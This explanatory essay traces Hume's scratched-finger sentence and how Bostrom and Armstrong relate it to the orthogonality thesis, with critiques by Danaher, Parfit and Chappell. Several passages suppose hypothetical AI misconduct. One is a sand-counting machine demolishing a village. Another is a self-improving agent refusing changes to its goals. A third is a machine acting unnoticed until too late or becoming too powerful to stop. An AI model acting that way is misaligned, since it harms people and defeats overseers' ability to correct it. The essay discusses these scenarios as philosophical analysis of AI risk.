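# Hume's Scratched-Finger Passage in Writing on the Orthogonality Thesis

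## What does Hume's sentence say, and what was it meant to show?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) published his *Treatise of Human Nature* in three books in 1739 and 1740. The second book is about the passions, Hume's word for desires, aversions and emotions. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will* (cited as *Treatise* 2.3.3, for Book 2, Part 3, Section 3), Hume wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" for someone "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He means that a person who would rather see the world end than suffer a scratch has not made any mistake in reasoning. The sentence is in the section's sixth paragraph, the scratched-finger passage, along with two other examples that people who quote it often leave out.

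More than two and a half centuries later, people who write about artificial intelligence took up the sentence because it resembles a claim of theirs, the orthogonality thesis. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, stated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom meant roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph where almost every point marks an agent that could exist. For example, an extremely intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or working out the digits of pi. He allowed a few exceptions.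 A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's imagined person can know all the facts, draw every inference correctly and still prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Bostrom's machine can likewise plan superbly and use that skill only to count grains of sand. In neither case does better reasoning remove the goal. But Hume was writing about people, against the moral philosophers of his day, and his argument for the sentence has steps that one can accept or reject separately.

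### The argument of *Treatise* 2.3.3

Hume opened the section by complaining that moral philosophers, ancient and modern, talk of a combat between passion and reason, side with reason, and call people virtuous only so far as they obey reason. He set out to prove, against them, that reason alone can never move anyone to act and that it can never oppose a passion in determining what a person does.

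Hume began by describing two kinds of reasoning. In demonstration, people compare ideas, as they do in mathematics. In probable reasoning, they learn from experience about the world, and above all about what causes what. Demonstration does not start any action by itself. Hume's example is a merchant who totals his accounts with someone to learn what sum will pay his debt. Without some such purpose, he would have no use for the arithmetic.

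Probable reasoning is closer to action. In Hume's account, someone first expects pain or pleasure from a thing. The expectation produces an aversion or a desire, which then spreads to whatever might bring the thing about or prevent it, and the person reasons to find out what that is. A man with toothache who learns that a dentist can end the pain starts to want the dentist. Had he learned that cloves would end it, he would have wanted cloves. His reasoning affects what he does, but his motive comes from the pain. In support, Hume argued that someone who cares about neither of two things will not be motivated by discovering that one causes the other.

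His second point follows from the first. Only an opposing impulse can hold a passion back. If reason could supply that impulse, it would sometimes produce an action by itself when nothing opposed it, and Hume had just argued that it never does. So only another passion can check a passion. Here he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He conceded that readers might find this opinion somewhat extraordinary, and offered further considerations to confirm it, including the scratched-finger passage.

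Hume's main argument is that a passion cannot contradict reason because it cannot be false. On his account, a belief is a kind of copy that represents things as being a certain way, and it is false when they are otherwise. Something contradicts reason only when it is false in this way, by disagreeing with the object it represents. A passion is not a copy of anything. An angry man is in a certain state, just as he might be thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall, and calling his anger false makes no more sense than calling his height false.

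Scholars call this the representation argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, it differs in kind from the two arguments before it. Those treat reason and passion as forces and rely on observation of how people come to act, while this one depends on what sort of thing a passion is. The scratched-finger sentence needs this argument because showing that reason never moves anyone to act would not show that reason cannot judge what people want, just as a judge can condemn a man without touching him.

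Interpreters disagree about whether the representation argument is sound. One difficulty is that Hume's own theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions* explains, gives pride both a cause, such as a beautiful estate, and an object, the self. A state that has an object seems to refer to something, but Hume had said that anger no more refers to an object than thirst does. A defender can make the narrower claim that a passion may be about a thing without being a copy of it, and that may be all the argument needs. Hume left the argument out of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). When he returned to the topic of 2.3.3 in his *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), he kept the doctrine that reason by itself moves nobody but dropped both the representation argument and the scratched-finger example.

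### When a passion may count as unreasonable

People do call fears and hopes unreasonable, and Hume allowed two cases in which a passion can be called that. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a child fears a monster under the bed. Or a person acting on the passion may misjudge cause and effect and so choose means that will not achieve the end.

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume put both cases into one example. A man sees a disagreeable fruit at a distance, mistakes it for a delicious one, and then tries to reach it in a way that cannot succeed. Hume counted these as two errors and added that no third can enter into reasoning about action. Even in these two cases, he held, the fault lies strictly in the judgment, and people attribute it to the passion by speaking loosely. Once the man is convinced that the fruit tastes bad, his longing stops,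 so the supposed conflict between reason and passion never takes place.

The same test applies to the scratched finger. A man might prefer the end of the world because he falsely believes that a scratch would give him a fatal infection, or because he has forgotten that his finger is part of the world. Hume would accept calling this preference unreasonable, in the sense that it rests on a false belief. But if the man makes no such mistake, understands exactly what each outcome involves, and still prefers the end of the world, he has committed neither of the two errors, and on Hume's account a preference cannot be contrary to reason in any other way.

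Hume says that the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" a passion free of both errors, so "not contrary to reason" means only that reason recommends neither the preference nor its opposite. He did not hold that the preference is morally acceptable. In Book 3 he wrote that actions may be laudable or blameable but cannot be reasonable or unreasonable, so the two pairs of words differ in meaning. In his theory of morals, blame comes from the feelings of those who contemplate a character, so he could call a man with this preference a monster, though not illogical.

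Hume made the same point in the *Enquiry*, in calmer language that is closer to the vocabulary of final goals. In "Concerning Moral Sentiment", he imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no answer. Hume argued that reasons of this kind must end at something a person wants for its own sake. Reason can examine each step, such as whether exercise does much for this man's health, but it does not supply the last one.

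### The companion examples

Hume's passage covers extreme selflessness as well as extreme selfishness. Someone who reads the scratched-finger sentence alone will probably take it to be about selfishness, since it says that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's own finger is not contrary to reason. In the next sentence, Hume says it is equally consistent with reason for him to choose his own total ruin to prevent the least uneasiness of "an Indian or person wholly unknown to ...". For a British reader in 1739, an Indian was someone very far away. The second example is as disproportionate as the first, but in it Hume sacrifices himself for a stranger's slight benefit.

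With these two examples, Hume denied that reason requires either impartiality or prudence. A critic of the egoist might call it irrational to prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger, because a rational person counts others' pains as heavily as his own. Another critic might call it irrational to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, because nobody can rationally throw himself away for a trifle.

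Hume's last example concerns only a man's own good. A man may prefer his lesser good to his greater, and want the lesser more warmly. Hume calls the lesser good "acknowledg'd", so the man knows which good is greater and still wants the other more. Hume found this no more remarkable than a one-pound weight raising a hundred pounds because it has the better position. In the same way, a man may want a small pleasure close at hand more than a large one far off. This example is the most ordinary of the three. Hardly anyone would choose the end of the world over a scratch, but people stay up too late knowing that they will regret it, and Hume remarked a few paragraphs later that men often act knowingly against their interest. He thus judged this common failing to be no more contrary to reason than two preferences that verge on madness.

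Interpreters dispute whether Hume thought reason at least requires people to take the known means to their ends, and none of the examples settles the dispute.

### Calm passions, and why nobody prefers the finger

An obvious objection to Hume's claim that reason is powerless against passion is that people resist their passions every day, and when they do, it feels as though reason has won. For example, a woman who wants to shout at her employer thinks of her rent and keeps quiet.

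Hume answered that another passion stopped her, and that she failed to recognise it as one. Some desires are calm, meaning that they stir up little feeling and people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. He listed benevolence, resentment, the love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Reasoning also stirs up little feeling, so people mistake these desires for reason. In the *Dissertation*, for example, a man who is diligent in his profession "from reason" acts from a calm desire for riches, and one who sticks to justice "from reason" acts from a calm regard for the public good or his own reputation.

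Hume's calm passions can be strong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, and much of his picture depends on this. On his account, a person has strength of mind when their calm passions usually prevail over the violent ones, although nobody manages this all the time. Hume counts whatever resists a passion as another passion because, as he argued earlier, only something able to move a person can hold that person back. One may object that this saves his theory by definition, and anyone who doubts the earlier argument will find the calm passions less convincing as evidence for it.

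They do explain how Hume could write the scratched-finger sentence without expecting to meet anyone it describes. An ordinary person asked to choose between a scratch and the end of the world will take the scratch at once, without visible emotion, and will probably say that any rational being would do the same. Hume would also expect this choice, but he would attribute it to the love of life, kindness to children and benevolence, which are strong in nearly everyone and so calm that people mistake them for reason.

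Hume was confident that human beings are much alike in what they want. In *Of liberty and necessity*, two sections before the scratched-finger passage, he wrote that motives work on people as regularly as causes work in nature. He thought a traveller who reported a country of people exactly like those in Plato's *Republic* or Hobbes's *Leviathan* would be believed as little as one who described a northern climate where fruit ripened in winter. A report of a nation whose people preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger would presumably be disbelieved too.

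Hume is more direct in the *Enquiry*. In the section *Why Utility pleases*, he argued that no man out walking would tread as willingly on the gouty toes of a stranger he has no quarrel with as on the pavement. Even a very selfish person, he thought, leans a little towards the good of others when his own interest is not at stake, and no one is absolutely indifferent to their happiness and misery. He added that perhaps no one has ever felt absolute and disinterested malice. In the *Treatise* he had allowed for a kind of malice, an unprovoked desire to harm someone, but he explained it by the pleasure people take in comparing another's misery with their own condition.

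These are claims about what human beings happen to be like. Hume supported them from experience and declined to look for a deeper explanation of fellow-feeling. He also imagined an absolutely spiteful creature. If one existed, he wrote, all its sentiments would be the opposite of human ones, and whatever served mankind would displease it. He did not suggest that such a creature would have to reason badly.

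### Three claims that go under Hume's name

Hume's scratched-finger sentence is about whether reason can find fault with a preference that involves no false belief and no bad choice of means. It is often cited with two of his other ideas, and the three are easily confused, but each concerns a different question.

The Humean theory of motivation, a modern theory named after Hume, is about what causes people to act. It holds that beliefs alone cannot motivate action and that some desire is always necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a person who believes that an antibiotic will cure an infection. That belief may not move her to act, but if she also believes that she has the infection and wants to be well, she may take the drug. According to the article, the theory is probably still the dominant view among philosophers. Its supporters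 include moral realists such as Michael Smith and Peter Railton, who think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants, as well as philosophers who deny that moral judgments state facts at all. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon are among those who reject it, because they think a moral belief can itself produce motivation.

One can accept the theory of motivation and reject the scratched-finger sentence. A philosopher may think that every action requires a desire and also that some desires are irrational, such as the desire to save one's finger from a scratch even if the world is destroyed. A philosopher could also accept the sentence and reject the theory, holding that this desire is not contrary to reason but that a belief about duty can move someone without any desire.

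Hume may not have been a Humean in the full modern sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a section in Book 1 of the *Treatise* where he seems to say plainly that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause passions. A belief could then start the process by producing the desire that moves the person, which is what some modern opponents of the Humean theory hold about moral beliefs. The modern theory may be stricter than Hume was, insofar as it requires a desire that existed before the belief.

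The is-ought distinction concerns inference and comes from a different passage, at the end of the main text of the first section of Book 3, which appeared in 1740, nearly two years after the first two books, as Mattey notes in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*. Hume wrote that in every system of morality he had met, the author reasons for a while about God or human affairs in sentences joined by "is", and then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" in it. He argued that the new word expresses a new relation, and that authors should explain how they derive it from the old ones but do not. Such a derivation seemed to him "altogether inconceivable".

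The dominant twentieth-century reading is that Hume meant no conclusion about value follows validly from purely factual premises, a principle R. M. Hare and others call Hume's Law. Other interpreters think he meant something weaker. On one such reading, nobody can first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without some feeling of approval or disapproval, but a person who already has the moral concepts may draw moral conclusions from facts. These interpreters point out that Hume often does so himself.

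Neither reading settles whether it is contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A philosopher could fully accept Hume's Law, that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is", and still believe that we grasp some moral truths directly by reason, without deriving them from facts. That philosopher could then hold that the preference is contrary to reason.

Hume did connect these matters. In Book 3, he starts from his argument in 2.3.3 that reason alone moves nobody to act, adds that morality plainly does move people, and concludes that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. He also repeats the representation argument there at greater length, but without the scratched finger.

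## How does Bostrom use Hume, and why does he say the thesis does not need him?

Bostrom names Hume in both of his main statements of the orthogonality thesis but doesn't quote the scratched-finger sentence in either. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he turns to Hume directly after stating the thesis and sums up the Humean theory of motivation in one sentence. A footnote cites three recent defences of the theory, by Michael Smith, David Lewis and Neil Sinhababu. His reference list includes all three but nothing by Hume.

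The thesis returns in chapter 7 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made it widely known. There he moved his discussion of Hume into an endnote and kept only a parenthesis in the chapter, where he says that the thesis does not presuppose the Humean theory of motivation or "that basic preferences cannot be irrational". The scratched-finger sentence appears in neither the chapter nor the endnotes, and neither the bibliography nor the index has an entry for Hume.

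Bostrom took from Hume a theory about what makes people act. He comes near the subject of the scratched-finger sentence only at the end of the parenthesis, where he says his thesis does not need the claim that basic preferences, those that do not rest on any other, can never be irrational. Hume held a view very close to that claim.

Bostrom made other changes between the 2012 paper and the 2014 book that further separate the thesis from Hume. He cut the flat statement that belief and motive are separate, which had ended his summary of Hume in the paper. He also added a guess that readers resist the thesis because it has a "superficial resemblance" to some traditional positions that philosophers have long debated. The thesis should seem more credible, he wrote, once readers see that its scope is narrower. His first example of these positions is the Humean theory.

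Lincoln Cannon (2014), in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, compared the two versions and noticed another change. Bostrom had called the exceptions to the thesis "weak constraints" in the paper, but called them "qualifications" in the book. Cannon thought that these exceptions, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis, because countless goals are too large for any given mind and countless others undermine themselves. This is a fair objection to the thesis taken literally, but it barely affects the case that worries Bostrom, a very intelligent machine with a very simple goal. Cannon also accepted that final goals could vary far more among possible minds than people would guess from their dealings with humans and animals.

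### The objection that the Humean theory would answer

Bostrom brought in the Humean theory because it would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, for example about what is good, and that those beliefs would give it certain motives. If so, high intelligence could not be combined with every final goal.

The philosopher John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, called this the motivating-belief objection and set it out in steps. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs. Accurate moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them to act accordingly, and they rule out some goals. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that there are some final goals it cannot have.

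Suppose a village stands on part of the beach where Bostrom's sand-counting machine is at work. According to the objection, if demolishing the village to reach the sand underneath is wrong, a clever enough machine will discover this, and the discovery will motivate it to leave the village alone.

On the Humean theory, the discovery alone would not move the machine to act. The machine would also need a desire to avoid doing wrong, which nobody gave it. But only the strict modern form of the theory blocks the objection. If a moral belief could cause a new desire to act well, the objector could add that step to the argument and reach the same conclusion.

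Danaher pointed out that the objection could also fail for a reason unrelated to Hume. If nothing is really right or wrong, accurate moral beliefs rule out no goals. If intelligent agents also tend to discover this, high intelligence would be compatible with nearly any goal. Danaher did not argue that this kind of nihilism is true, and he noted that a thorough nihilist might also have no ultimate goal.

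Bostrom wrote that the thesis can draw support from the Humean theory but "does not presuppose it". If he had rested his case on the theory, readers who side with opponents such as Nagel and McDowell would have rejected his case too.

Bostrom's positive case for the thesis is short and does not mention Hume. He asks the reader to picture a space of all possible minds, with human minds in one small cluster. Even two people who seem as different as the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close together in that space. An artificial mind could lie far outside the cluster, and a search for the best plan can serve any goal. Danaher remarked that this is hardly a formal defence, and that Bostrom mostly tries to make the thesis plausible by answering objections.

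To answer the motivating-belief objection without relying on Hume, Bostrom described three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. If he only wants to show that the thesis does not presuppose the Humean theory, each of them only has to be coherent. But to answer the objection, he needs at least one of them to describe a machine that is actually possible. Danaher holds him to this higher standard, which is still not very high, since the thesis is about what could exist in principle. Bostrom notes in the paper that the thesis does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine the goal of their choice.

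### A desire that outweighs the belief

A belief may move an agent in one direction while a desire moves it more strongly in another. Bostrom suggests that any agent, however intelligent, could pursue any course of action if it happened to have desires of "sufficient, overriding strength". The sand-counting machine might believe that demolition is wrong, and the belief might influence it enough that it leaves the sand under the village until last, but it would still take that sand. People often behave this way. A man may believe that he should visit his father in hospital, and the belief may give him some motivation to go, but he stays at home to watch the football.

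Danaher questioned in 2012 whether this is possible. If moral beliefs motivate at all, he thought, they probably motivate very strongly, because a moral belief gives a person a decisive reason to act. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), he expected a staunch moral realist to reject Bostrom's suggestion and say that moral beliefs are likely to overwhelm everything else, whatever the agent's final goals.

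But someone can have a decisive reason to act without having a decisive motive. The man watching football may agree that he has decisive reason to be at the hospital and still want more to watch the game. To rule out the sand-counting machine, the realist has to show that no possible agent could hold a true moral belief and want something else more, and this man looks like a counterexample. The realist can answer that the man does not fully understand that he ought to go, and that he would go if he did. But the more it takes to understand a moral truth fully, the easier it is to imagine a machine that plans brilliantly without ever understanding one.

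Another doubt is whether the desire would last as the agent grew more intelligent. In the paper Bostrom wrote of "standing" desires, and in the book only of "certain" desires. The question came up in *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 online reading group discussion of these pages. One participant argued that an agent clever enough to improve itself would refuse any improvement that made it stop wanting what it wants now, since accepting would make it less likely to get it. Another imagined a man of very low intelligence who wants little beyond food, sleep, sexual pleasure and freedom from pain, but who also has a faint wish to become more than he is. The participant asked whether the man would still want only those things if magic made him a genius.

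He probably would not, if he is like other people. But that is a prediction about how a human mind would develop, and the thesis is about which minds are possible. A genius who wants only food and sleep could exist even if nobody who starts out like the man in the story would become one. The story matters more to engineers who plan to start with a simple system and let it improve itself, because they would need to know whether its goals would stay the same as it does.

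### Intelligence without the moral beliefs

Even if moral beliefs always motivated whoever held them, they could not motivate a machine that never acquired them. Bostrom suggests that a machine might be arbitrarily intelligent without having any beliefs of this kind. To get at the sand under the village, the machine needs to know about foundations and tides, and about how the villagers and the police will react. It probably needs to know that the villagers think demolition is wrong, because that is why they will resist, but whether they are right doesn't affect how many grains it counts.

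Bostrom makes a similar point about moral realism later in the paper. Even if there are objective moral facts that nobody can fully comprehend without being moved to act on them, an agent might be faultless at choosing means to its ends and still lack the faculty needed to comprehend those facts.

In 2012, Danaher was puzzled by Bostrom's idea that an intelligent agent could lack some true beliefs. He thought that having more accurate beliefs was close to part of what it means to be more intelligent, and he did not see how anyone could be good at choosing means without them. By 2014 he had softened his view, reasoning that intelligence in Bostrom's sense means getting what one wants, which an agent might manage with some false beliefs. He compared this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours whatever helps genes survive and so does not guarantee minds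 that believe what is true. Danaher acknowledged that many people dispute this argument and that an AI's builders would presumably want it to have true beliefs. He still found the claim hard to defeat, because Bostrom claims only that intelligence may not guarantee true beliefs on the subjects people would like.

The comparison with Plantinga makes the suggestion sound more radical than it is. A machine with false beliefs about tides and concrete would be bad at its job, but Bostrom can allow it true beliefs about everything that affects the count. He only needs it to lack beliefs in any moral truths, and lacking those would not affect the count.

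A realist can try to show that a machine that didn't grasp moral truths would be worse at achieving its goals. Almost any large-scale goal affects people, and people resist what harms them, so the machine has to predict what they will do. If moral truths shape human behaviour, perhaps nobody can predict people accurately in new situations without grasping those truths. And if whoever grasps them is moved by them, a machine that had learned enough to outwit humanity would also have learned not to harm it. Much of the thesis would survive this argument, since a superintelligent machine could still have the goal of calculating the digits of pi. But the argument would rule out combining great intelligence with goals that badly harm people, which is the combination that worries Bostrom.

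The argument has exceptions even if every step is true. The machine would not have to predict anyone's reactions if nobody noticed what it was doing until too late, or if it were too powerful for people to stop. It might also learn about morality only implicitly, well enough to make predictions but not in a form that motivates it.

The weakest step is from prediction to moral understanding. An atheist can predict when observant Muslims will fast without believing that God commands it. A con man relies on his victims' scruples and may understand them very well. To predict the villagers, the machine needs to know what they believe about right and wrong, and those beliefs affect what they do in the same way whether they are true or false. The machine could reason about the villagers' morality without accepting any of it, just as a lawyer can work out how a judge will rule from principles the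 lawyer thinks are mistaken. This gives a reply to a realist who says that people sometimes reach new moral conclusions because they see the truth, so anyone predicting them would have to see it too.

### A system with no beliefs or desires

The motivating-belief objection depends on the agent having beliefs. Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that it has no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires. He uses the more neutral term "optimization process" for such a system. An example might be a program that generates an enormous number of plans, simulates each one, and carries out the plan that ends with the most grains counted. Nothing in the program amounts to a belief that demolition is wrong, so no such belief can motivate it.

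One could easily object that the simulation is the program's beliefs and the count is its desire. In 2014, Danaher similarly found it hard to imagine an AI with no counterpart to belief or desire, partly because it is so unclear what would count as a counterpart, but he accepted that such an AI might be possible.

In 2012 Danaher had made a sharper criticism. In the paper, Bostrom had ended this suggestion by adding that it would work if people could build the system to pursue any given final goal. Danaher called that little more than a restatement of the orthogonality thesis, and he was right, because whether such a system could have any given goal is the point in dispute. Bostrom cut the sentence from the book and does not say why. Without it the suggestion is no longer circular. It still gives a reason to think that an objection about beliefs would not apply to such a system, but no reason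 to think that engineers could give the system whatever goal they chose.

Danaher was inclined to believe some version of the motivating-belief objection, but he thought there were decent arguments against it too. Given that uncertainty and the possible danger, he wrote, people should probably proceed "as if" the thesis were true. Someone who thinks the thesis is false could also follow this advice, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

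### Whether Bostrom has really left Hume behind

Danaher thought that Bostrom "wisely avoids" the Humean theory, since it may be false. When the organiser of the reading group quoted Danaher's review, a commenter replied that the theory is correct and that Bostrom is "splitting hairs" by keeping the thesis apart from it. The commenter argued that a motive is strong or weak only in comparison with other motives. If desires can overwhelm motivating beliefs, then those beliefs motivate only weakly, and the Humean theory is close enough to the truth that the difference doesn't matter. The commenter thought the suggestion about missing moral beliefs was no further from Hume, because it amounts to saying that the thoughts an agent uses to predict events are separate from the thoughts that move it to act, which could be read as a statement of the Humean theory.

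The Humean theory claims much more than Bostrom needs, which the commenter overlooks in the point about strength. According to that theory, no agent ever acts from belief alone. Bostrom needs only the possibility of one machine whose desires outweigh its moral beliefs. Nagel could accept that possibility and still say that a woman who gives up her seat on the bus may do so simply because she believes she should.

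The commenter's version of the claim about separate kinds of thought works only if "belief" refers to nothing but predictions. A moral belief that moves someone to act would then not count as a belief, and McDowell, who thinks such beliefs exist, would agree with the theory he rejects.

The commenter has a point about the machine itself. If its desires always win, or if it has no moral beliefs, it will behave just as it would if the Humean theory were true of everyone. Learning more will make it better at counting sand but won't change what it wants. The distinction matters more for who can accept the thesis. A reader who is sure that Hume was wrong about human beings need not reject the thesis for that reason.

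### Why intelligence and not rationality

Bostrom also avoided a commitment to Hume by choosing the word "intelligence". He points out that the thesis is not about rationality or reason. Some philosophers mean more by "rational" than skill at getting what one wants, and think that a fully rational person would not have certain desires.

Bostrom takes his example from Parfit (1984), who in *Reasons and Persons* imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man cares equally about how pleasant every part of his future will be, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain that day as much as anyone would. His indifference is simply a fact about him and does not rest on any belief about Tuesdays. If he needs an operation and can have it on Monday with a little soreness or on Tuesday in agony, he books it for Tuesday.

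Parfit argued that a preference like this is irrational. Judging by the scratched-finger passage, Hume would have had to say that it is not contrary to reason, because the man believes nothing false and chooses means that work. Elsewhere in the book, Parfit discusses an Instrumental Theory, on which people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. Since no desire is irrational on this theory, he observes, "it could be rational to do anything". In an interview, Parfit (1995) rejected the view that people can care about anything, whatever the facts, which his interviewer said is usually credited to Hume. Parfit called it the dominant view in much of philosophy and economics.

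Bostrom takes no side in this dispute. Parfit's man may be as irrational as Parfit says and still be able to find out which surgeon is free on Tuesday, compare the costs and get himself to the hospital on time. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean this sort of skill, and someone can have a great deal of it while lacking what he calls sensitivity to "objective reason". In the book, Bostrom makes the same point about a machine that wants only to make paperclips. There may be a sense of "rational" in which no such machine could be fully rational, but it could still have "awesome faculties of instrumental reasoning", and those would determine how much it could affect the world.

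Danaher called this a "dubious definitional game". He thought that if Parfit's example works, it is because someone very good at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to future Tuesdays. The indifference would clash with the man's other desires, or with his belief that he will still exist on Tuesday.

Some of this is right, because the man's preferences can cost him money. Suppose he is due to have a mild pain on Wednesday. On Monday he pays ten pounds to exchange it for agony on Tuesday, which he does not yet care about. On Tuesday morning he cares very much, and pays another ten pounds to switch back. He is now twenty pounds poorer and still due to have the mild pain on Wednesday. But a skilful planner would foresee this on Monday and would either keep his money or make the exchange impossible to undo, without having to start caring about future Tuesdays. On the other six days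 of the week, he would even have some reason to wish that he could stop minding pain when Tuesday comes, because his change of heart each Tuesday upsets his plans.

Parfit's position also helps Bostrom more than Danaher's criticism suggests. Richard Chappell (2007), in *Reflecting on Irrational Desires*, explains that Parfit compared the Instrumental Theory with two others. On the Deliberative Theory, what people have reason to do depends on what they would want after ideal reflection. On the Critical Theory, which Parfit defended, some desires are irrational in themselves. Parfit discussed apocalyptic desires, among others, and imagined a defender of the Deliberative Theory saying that nobody who thought clearly and knew the facts would have them. He answered that this is hard to predict, and that a complete theory should call such desires irrational in any case. So Parfit left open that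 a person might think clearly, know all the facts and still want something irrational, and Bostrom needs little more than this possibility.

Chappell thought Parfit was wrong here. In Chappell's view, an irrational desire is simply one that would not survive ideal reflection, and a theory that listed the bad desires without any reasoning to show they were bad would be "a theory of revelation, not rationality". If Chappell is right, clear thinking and rational desires are harder to separate than Parfit supposed. Bostrom would then have to say that ideal reflection takes more than skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, which seems defensible. To reflect in Chappell's sense, people have to ask whether their ends are worth having, and asking that would not help a sand-counting machine achieve its goal unless the answer helped it count.

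Danaher and Bostrom therefore disagree about whether skill with means can exist without good judgement about ends, not only about how to define "intelligence". Bostrom can use the word as he likes, but his definition does not guarantee that one can exist without the other. He thinks that skill can exist without good judgement, while Danaher suspects that enough skill would bring some good judgement with it.

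Bostrom gives no reason for leaving out the scratched-finger sentence, but his wording suggests that he may have wanted to avoid a dispute over it. The sentence is a claim about reason, so if he had introduced the thesis with it, readers who agree with Parfit could have answered that the preference is obviously irrational. He would then have had to defend Hume or explain why it does not matter whether Hume was right. He avoids this by quoting Parfit's description of the man at length and allowing that Parfit may be correct. Another possible explanation is that he mentions Hume only for the theory of motivation, and the scratched finger is not part of that theory.

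## What does Armstrong take from Hume?

Bostrom had defended the orthogonality thesis mostly by answering objections. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to give positive arguments for it. He asked for suggestions in a post on the web forum LessWrong, *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, and posted a draft paper there in 2012. Armstrong mentioned Hume in two sentences of the finished version, *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He reported Bostrom's view that the thesis does not depend on the Humean theory of motivation. He also called the thesis, directly after stating it, "analogous to Hume's thesis about the independence of reason and morality".

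Armstrong did not quote the scratched-finger sentence. He cited the *Treatise* as a whole, with the date 1739 and no page number. The scratched-finger sentence is in Book 2, published in 1739, but Hume argued for the independence of reason and morality mainly in Book 3, published in 1740. Armstrong's date doesn't show that he had Book 2 in mind, because writers often use 1739 for the whole work.

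Hume does connect the two parts of the *Treatise*, though. In Book 3, he refers readers back to the section that contains the scratched finger instead of repeating all his arguments. A reader who looked up the thesis Armstrong mentions could follow that reference to the scratched finger, but Armstrong's own analogy concerns the conclusion about morality.

### Intelligence for reason, final goals for morality

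Armstrong wrote that the orthogonality thesis applies Hume's idea more narrowly, replacing "reason" with "intelligence" and "morality" with "final goals", which he called "normatively thinner" concepts. Bostrom had already avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean something "normatively thicker" by it. A normatively thick word implies approval or disapproval. For example, calling a choice reasonable partly expresses approval of it, but someone can call a burglar efficient without approving of burglary.

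Hume defined reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood, and he thought it could not produce action without a passion. Armstrong defined artificial intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations, though he thought "efficiency" would be a better word. A being that wanted nothing could therefore have reason in Hume's sense but not intelligence in Armstrong's. Because his definition depends on goals, Armstrong needed a way to tell whether a machine has one. His informal test is that if a machine ends up making ice cream from very different starting positions, making ice cream is among its goals.

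This first substitution removes reason as a standard for judging what people want. A preference that is contrary to reason has something wrong with it, while an inefficient preference only gets in the way of some other aim. Hume's question is whether it is contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch. That question can't be asked in Armstrong's terms, which only allow us to ask whether such a man could be good at getting what he wants.

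The second substitution removes the question of whether a goal is right. Armstrong made it because words like "ethics" encourage people to imagine machines as human. He had opened the paper with human examples, contrasting the humanitarian Einstein with the vindictive Newton and also citing Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological warfare experiments. He took these lives only as a hint that intelligence has little effect on ethics, and a hand-picked list can't show more than that. Final goals include making ice cream, which few people would call either moral or immoral. Armstrong's thesis also leaves out what Hume was explaining, which is where moral distinctions come from. A philosopher who believes that reason discovers moral truths can therefore accept the thesis, provided that a machine could be efficient without discovering them or without caring about them.

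Armstrong also had a tactical reason for his choice of words. In the comments on the draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he explained that philosophers would get defensive if he attacked or even mentioned moral realism. He hoped to avoid the issue by narrowing the connotations of his terms. A realist might then finish the paper still believing that all rational beings will be moral, but worried that an AI could be efficient without being rational.

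The new vocabulary does change how the opposing view sounds. Armstrong thought it plausible, on first hearing, that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but it seemed ridiculous to him that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He borrowed a question from a LessWrong commenter, Paul Crowley, about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Another commenter answered that one could equally ask how good it would have to be before it started making paperclips, since the dispute is about machines with general intelligence. That reply seems right. Changing the words can expose an assumption but can't show that it is false, so Armstrong still needed arguments.

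### Why he set moral realism aside

Armstrong's sentence comparing the thesis to Hume's is the same in the draft and the published paper, but he changed what he wrote about Bostrom. In the draft he reported only that Bostrom had argued that the thesis does not depend on the Humean theory, before making his own case. In the published paper he added that the thesis could still be true under other philosophical theories, and acknowledged that it is related to arguments about moral realism. The published version is closer to Bostrom, whose three routes were meant to show how the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory were false.

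Armstrong had described Bostrom's paper more loosely on the forum. When a reader suggested that anyone looking for published arguments could start with Hume's *Treatise*, Armstrong replied that Bostrom spent most of his paper arguing that "Hume isn't needed", although Bostrom gave his three routes only one paragraph.

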